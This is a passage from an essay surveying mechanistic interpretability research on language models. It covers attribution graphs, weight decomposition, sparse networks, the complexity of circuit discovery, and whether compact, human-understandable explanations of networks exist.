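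To study a single prompt, they add the missing amounts back as error terms, so that the substitute gives exactly the original output. They then draw an attribution graph of how strongly each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Full graphs are too large to read, and cutting them down leaves more unexplained. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 features and other nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 means that no influence comes from errors or omitted nodes. The score fell to 0.70 when the graph was cut to 55 nodes, and to 0.58 at 27 nodes. The graphs also don't explain how the attention heads select which earlier words to draw on. Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

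A substitute can match the outputs while working in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the substitute and the original, and found that the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. A post on the forum LessWrong, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, describes a small logical network whose steps were known in advance. The cross-layer transcoder represented the network's chain of steps as a sum of single steps. The penalty on active features encouraged this shorter but false description.

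In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them and used the result to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the original model's loss. For three models, this limit was lower than the loss from guessing tokens at random, so the autoencoder's features keep some of the predictive information, but beating random guessing is a low standard.

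The substitute is a long description of the model, although its account of one token is short. Naming 235 features out of 30 million takes less than 6,000 bits, but using that account also requires the dictionary, which has one list of weights for reading and others for writing for each of the 30 million features.

### Splitting up the weights

Features describe activations, which are the results of a computation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided up the weights instead. They trained a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and wrote each of 24 weight matrices as a sum of very simple ones:

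W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term, called a subcomponent, computes how far its input points in one direction, v, and writes the result along another direction, u. Training adjusts the subcomponents so that they add up to nearly the original weights and the model needs as few of them as possible on each token. Removing any combination of the subcomponents not needed on that token, wholly or partly, must also barely change the model's output.

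The last condition excludes fake explanations. Without it, someone could invent a separate piece for every training text, built to give the right output on that text and ignored on all others. Together the pieces would reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly, but they would amount to a lookup table. To enforce the condition, an automatic search looks for the most damaging combination of removals, and training then reduces the damage.

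The finished decomposition had 9,972 subcomponents in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text with different portions kept. They also compared each result with the original model's progress during training:

| What they kept | Loss | Share of the original training that reaches this loss |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
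| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| The necessary ones and random portions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those rated at all necessary | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those rated more than half necessary | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column makes small gaps look large, because the loss falls very slowly late in training. A loss of 2.71 corresponds to choosing between about 15 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.02 to choosing between about 20. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier result in which GPT-4, with a single layer replaced by a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, predicted text about as well as it had after 10% of its training.

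The decomposition was less successful when tested with a search for combinations of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents whose removal would damage the model's predictions. After 20 steps of this search, the predictions differed from the original model's by 0.83 on a standard measure, and after 320 steps by 40.2, so some of these combinations matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because a search can also exploit random noise in parts the model is not really using, but they think a better decomposition would be more robust than this.

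Writing down all the subcomponents takes about as much space as the original matrices. A subcomponent of an attention matrix has 1,536 numbers and one of a hidden-layer matrix has 3,840, so all 9,972 take between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the 24 matrices contain 28 million. The description is shorter for an individual token, because the 205 subcomponents used for it take fewer than 800,000 numbers. This description leaves out how a second neural network selects the subcomponents for each token, which has not yet been explained.

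Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, but their method shortens the description of the weights that each token uses, which they acknowledge is "merely a proxy measure". They have no general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Their graphs show how strongly subcomponents influenced one another, but nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone. They also point out that calling the parts they find a network's true mechanisms presupposes that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

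### Networks trained to be easier to describe

Another approach is to train a network that is simpler from the start. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to stay at zero during training, so each unit had only a few connections. They then searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could still perform each of several simple tasks. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense networks that predicted text about equally well. Removing a circuit from the full network severely damaged the network's performance on that task, which shows that the network depended on it.

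One circuit implements a simple algorithm for closing quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

Setting more weights to zero makes a network of a given size worse at predicting text. Larger networks improve the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

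The study shows that a network trained with a limit on its connections can predict text fairly well and still have compact circuits for some tasks, but it doesn't show this for ordinary networks, which are trained without that limit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of dense networks.

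The comparison may also be unfair to dense networks. A dense network could have a small circuit that is visible only after a change of coordinates, and a search that removes ordinary units would miss it. Gao and colleagues have begun to connect the two kinds of network by training a sparse one alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that convert each network's activations into the other's. If the explanations carry over through these maps, explanations of sparse networks will also be evidence about dense ones.

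### Whether to keep trying

These mixed results have divided researchers. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that years of work had produced little of practical use, and that researchers are unlikely to compress terabytes of weights into something a person can grasp. They regard AI models as complex systems and prefer to study them from the top down, starting from representations spread across many units. They object mainly to building explanations up from small mechanisms, and they assume that useful descriptions above the weights exist.

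In December 2025, Neel Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned away from complete reverse-engineering. The team had found progress disappointing, and in its tests sparse autoencoders had done worse than much simpler methods at detecting harmful requests. It now chooses problems on which it can measure success and tries the simplest method first.

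Leo Gao, first author on the sparse networks study, defended the original goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that researchers are making real progress because they are finding simpler circuits that pass stricter tests. He also argued that a full understanding should still apply in untested situations, where a method chosen for its results on present examples might fail.

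In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose using renormalisation, a method physicists use to replace a detailed theory with a coarser one while keeping track of which details still matter. They aim to guarantee limits on the effect of everything an explanation leaves out. The proposal is still a research plan, but such limits would address the main weakness of the substitute models, whose errors grow from layer to layer.

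The two sides disagree mostly about how to spend research time. Sparse autoencoders' poor results are a good reason to stop using them to detect harmful requests, but are weak evidence that models have no algorithms, because the features the autoencoders learn may be the wrong variables. On the other hand, Gao's sparse circuits cannot show that the same effort would succeed on an ordinary model.

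### How much is left over

Published success rates depend heavily on what a test demands. The 96% figure for arithmetic comes from identifying which parts of the model matter while leaving their workings untouched. The figure falls to about 75% when formulas replace the inputs of selected units, even though the task is adding small numbers, one of the best-studied skills. A substitute that replaces all the hidden layers on varied text picks the same next token as the original model about half the time. These percentages measure different things, but they suggest that language models have many partial explanations above the level of their matrix operations, and that no existing explanation covers most of what any one model does.

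The residual shrinks when researchers use a larger dictionary of features, as Ameisen and colleagues found in both of their models. But a larger dictionary also makes the explanation longer, which may offset some of the reduction in error. By the standard of a two-part code, explanations improve only if the combined length of the dictionary, the rule for choosing features and the remaining errors falls, and none of these studies reports that total. The decomposition of weights is a better sign because it covers every layer's matrices without needing many more numbers than the originals contain, but its model has only about a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-J.

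## Explanations that exist but cannot be found or understood

Large parts of language models remain unexplained. These parts may have no explanation above the level of arithmetic, or they may have one that is too hard to find or that people cannot understand.

### A chip with a known design

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 processor used in the Apple I. The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers. This description is correct even though it doesn't mention individual transistors, so the chip has an algorithmic-level explanation.

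Jonas and Kording simulated the chip's 3,510 transistors while it started three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record everything and change anything, as researchers can with a neural network. In one analysis, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the game still reached its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and about 1,565 made no difference. The transistors form simple parts such as adders, and one game may happen to need a part that the others don't. Someone who knew nothing about the chip might instead conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

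In another analysis, they reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the six followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip uses these signals, but they reveal almost nothing about how it processes information. Neither analysis recovered the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions.

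So even with complete data, failing to find an organisation is weak evidence that none exists. The experiment doesn't show that neural networks have one, though, since a small team designed the 6502 out of separate parts and training doesn't build networks that way. Jonas and Kording also warn against generalising from processors to brains. They blame the methods for the failure, and note that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. Tests of causal abstraction have the advantage of starting from a specific hypothesis of this sort, though a researcher must first come up with it.

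### How hard it is to find a circuit

Researchers could hope to automate the search. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked how long one basic kind of search must take in multi-layer perceptrons, which are layered networks like the nine-number network. A sufficient circuit is a set of units that gives the same output as the whole network when all other units are removed. The problem is to decide whether a network has a sufficient circuit with no more than a given number of units, either for one input or for every possible input.

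A network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sets of units, far too many to try them all. Adolfi and colleagues proved that both versions of the problem are NP-hard, meaning that each is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though they have not proved it.

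One of the proofs turns a puzzle about acquaintances into a network. The puzzle is to decide, from a list of people and the pairs who know each other, whether some group of a given size all know one another. The network has one unit for each person, one for each of these pairs, and two more, so 100 people and 1,000 pairs make 1,102 units. This network has a sufficient circuit of 57 units exactly when ten of the people all know one another. The 57 consist of ten units for the people, 45 for the pairs among them, and the two extra ones. A quick way to find small circuits would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, and the puzzle is NP-hard.

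Finding a nearly minimal circuit is also hard. If the usual conjectures are true, no tractable method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or meet every percentage margin a user might choose. A looser guarantee, such as at most twice the smallest size, might still be possible.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, extended the analysis to many other questions, including these:

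| Question about a multi-layer perceptron | Result |
|---|---|
| Which few units are enough to reproduce its output on one input? | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| Which few units are enough on every input? | harder still, as far as anyone knows |
| Which few units change its output when removed? | NP-hard, even to approximate |
| Which few units switch its output when they take their values from another input? | NP-hard, even to approximate |
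| Which units respond to one given set of inputs but not to another? | tractable |
| Which units are enough on one input, if the set may be large but must include one it cannot do without? | tractable |

The fourth question is where an interchange intervention will work. Answering it for every input is harder than answering it for one input, because even checking a proposed circuit may mean trying an enormous number of inputs.

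The last question is easy because an investigator can remove units one at a time until the output changes. The units present just before the change are enough to give the right output, but not without the last one removed. That set may still contain hundreds of useless units. Adolfi and colleagues think a popular automatic method, which tests components one at a time and removes those that make little difference, finds circuits of this kind. That would explain why its results are sometimes interesting but often include unnecessary parts and fail on other inputs.

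Transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons, so the results matter for anyone searching a language model unit by unit. They also undermine the idea that networks are "glass boxes", since questions about a network can be slow to answer even for someone who can read and change every weight.

But NP-hardness concerns the worst case. No quick method works for every network, including networks that encode puzzles about acquaintances, which training may never produce. Many practical cases of NP-hard problems are easy. For example, existing programs are often good at solving satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the one-input versions of several circuit problems can be translated into satisfiability. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but think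 the mixed results of existing methods are evidence against this. Those results come from only a few methods, and nobody has established how hard the search is in a typical trained network.

Finding the smallest circuit is also a different task from finding an algorithm. Every network, whether or not it has a compact explanation, has a smallest sufficient circuit, because the whole network is sufficient. The theorems therefore concern whether anyone can find an explanation, not whether one exists. Researchers explained modular addition without searching through all the sets of units. They noticed waves in the weights, guessed what the waves were for, and tested the guess.

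### Whether people could understand the explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people will be able to understand an explanation if researchers find one. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to an intelligent system's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms cover only systems within "some explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. Until someone does, the principle is hard to refute, because a defender could claim that any incomprehensible system falls outside the class.

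The principle has been compared to an idea of the physicist David Deutsch. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and perhaps some minds can likewise understand anything that a comparable mind understands. A person with enough paper can simulate a computer too, by carrying out its program by hand. But someone who did one multiplication a second would need about 250 years to calculate a single token of a language model with 8 billion weights, and would know no more about the model's method at the end. Being able to follow every step is not enough for understanding, so the comparison gives the principle little support.

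Particular cases support it better. The network that adds modulo 113 uses school trigonometry. *Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024) reports that NeuroSAT, a network trained on satisfiability problems, had learned many of the concepts people used to design methods for these problems before machine learning, and rewrites the network as a textbook algorithm. These cases are a biased sample, though, because researchers recognise concepts they already have, and an unfamiliar concept is likely to end up in the residual.

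Chirimuuta argues that even if people could write out the equations inside a trained network, the equations would be much harder to understand than traditional models because they are nonlinear and have many more terms. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, respond by separating two problems: training doesn't supply an explanation, and the explanation may not be simple. Later analysis could solve the first problem without solving the second. Their main answer to Chirimuuta is that neuroscientists want to understand the brain, and a model that is hard to understand can still help them do so. That answer doesn't help when people want to understand the network itself.

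Crook and Kästner's account of understanding is more useful here. They hold that understanding comes in degrees. People understand something to the extent that they can roughly predict it without exact calculation, answer many kinds of question about it, and control it or at least describe how to. By this standard, someone can partly understand a network even if nobody could take in the whole explanation.

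A system can also have an algorithm that no one person understands. Programmers wrote every line of a large operating system, so it has an explanation above the level of the transistors, but nobody knows all of it. Similarly, a description of a language model's algorithm might fill a megabyte, about as much text as two novels. If the model has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, this description would be 16,000 times shorter than the list of weights, but still far too long for anyone to hold in mind at once.

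An explanation can also be hard to understand because it uses unfamiliar concepts. A person who has never met sines and cosines can't follow the method for modular addition, but can learn to. The same should be true of any concept with a short definition in familiar terms. A concept that people could never learn would probably need a very long definition, or require them to consider too many things at once. If the definition were as long as the weights, the explanation would not be compact. So a compact explanation that people can't understand has to be much shorter than the weights but still too long for a person to take in. For a large language model, that means a length between perhaps a few hundred pages and several gigabytes.

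### Whether capable systems converge

There may be a general reason to expect networks to use familiar concepts. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two systems that can do a hard task are likely to resemble each other. They call this the contravariance principle. For example, many different networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a plain background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand categories. If people and networks can both do the harder task, they may do it in similar ways.

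The first premise is that harder tasks have fewer solutions. This is true by definition if "harder" means that every solution to the harder task also solves the easier one. But it applies only to networks of a fixed size, and a larger network has more ways of doing any task. The second premise, that the remaining solutions are alike, doesn't follow from the first, because a small set can still contain very different solutions.

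Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, try to supply the missing step with a mathematical version of the principle. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map (plus a constant) turns one network's values into the other's, and strongly aligned if the individual units match, apart from their scale. They prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, and the task makes real use of each unit's nonlinearity, the networks are strongly aligned at the earlier layer.

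For example, suppose one network computes x₁ and x₂ in two units, and another computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. A linear map converts either pair into the other. Both networks then replace negative values with zero, so the first network's outputs bend where x₁ or x₂ is zero, and the second's bend where x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ is zero. A linear map cannot move these bends, so it can no longer convert one pair into the other. If the next layer is also weakly aligned and depends on all these units, the units must have matched from the start.

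The theorem guarantees that the proportion of matched units is at least

m / d

where m is the smallest number of units in that layer whose nonlinearity the task requires, and d is the number of units the layer has. If a task needs 60 units and the layer has 100, at least 60% of them match. If the layer has 10,000, the guarantee falls to 0.6%. A second theorem goes further. If two networks have no redundant units and are weakly aligned at a late layer, their units almost always match at the earlier layers too. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks.

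Some evidence fits this. Yamins and Nayebi describe image classifiers trained from different random seeds, whose layers were close to weakly aligned before each nonlinearity. The nonlinearity reduced this alignment, and the next layer's weights restored it. Networks that do better at a task also tend to predict brain recordings better, with early layers matching early visual areas and later layers matching later ones. But the task doesn't fully explain the match with brains, since untrained networks often predict brain activity well above chance.

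The assumption that networks have no redundant units is doubtful for large networks, which can still work after pruning removes many of their weights. Yamins and Nayebi say that this assumption and the assumption that training avoids the exceptional cases both remain to be tested. They find that individual units in transformers should match in the hidden layers, but not in the running total to which each layer adds its results.

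Networks learned several methods for modular addition, which is consistent with the principle because the task is easy. A more serious difficulty for the principle is that a hard task can contain many easy ones. Predicting text is hard overall, but it includes adding small numbers and closing quotation marks, each of which may have many good solutions.

Convergence would also not be enough to settle the dispute about levels. A description of structure shared by every capable network would apply to all of them, whatever their weights, but that structure could be as large as the networks themselves. Two networks that match unit for unit perform almost the same arithmetic, and there may be no shorter description of either. If Marr's Type 2 theories apply, one would even expect every unit in a network to be indispensable. The principle gives some reason to hope that networks use human concepts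 on tasks that people also do well, but much less reason on tasks that people can't do, such as predicting a protein's shape from its sequence.

### Explanations that only machines can use

A machine might still use an explanation that is too long for people. Whether it would then count as an explanation depends on what explanations are for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish epistemic explanations, which make a phenomenon understandable or predictable to someone, from ontic ones, which consist of the real things that produced the phenomenon, whether or not anyone understands them. They also hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts its user already has, and a machine may have concepts that people lack.

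*Explanatory Learning* (2022) offers a definition that could cover both kinds of user. An explanation is a statement, in some language, that one speaker can "install" in another, who can then predict cases they have never experienced. The speakers can be machines. This definition is too broad, because copying a network's weights into a second computer also lets that computer predict new cases, so the weights would count as an explanation of themselves. *Explanatory Learning* also requires a machine's hypothesis to be a statement that it accepts or rejects as a whole, not a set of numbers it can adjust gradually. This only partly avoids the problem, because someone could write out all the weights as one long statement.

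A machine-readable explanation therefore has to be shorter than the weights and pass the same tests as any other explanation. The signs of understanding that Crook and Kästner list could apply to machines too. For example, a program that used the explanation to predict a network's mistakes with a thousandth of the computation needed to run the network would have something the weights alone don't provide. ARC's surprise accounting also doesn't require a person to read the explanation.

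People could check such an explanation without understanding it by counting its bits, testing its predictions on new inputs, and changing the network to see whether the predicted effects follow. They would be trusting the explanation's track record rather than its content, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare to believing an oracle. These checks would not satisfy someone who wants to know how the network works, but they are enough to establish that an explanation exists.

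If a large network had a compact explanation above its matrix operations that no person ever understood, sceptics who deny that such an explanation exists would be wrong, but those who claim only that people will never understand large networks could still be right. Nobody has yet produced such an explanation for a language model.
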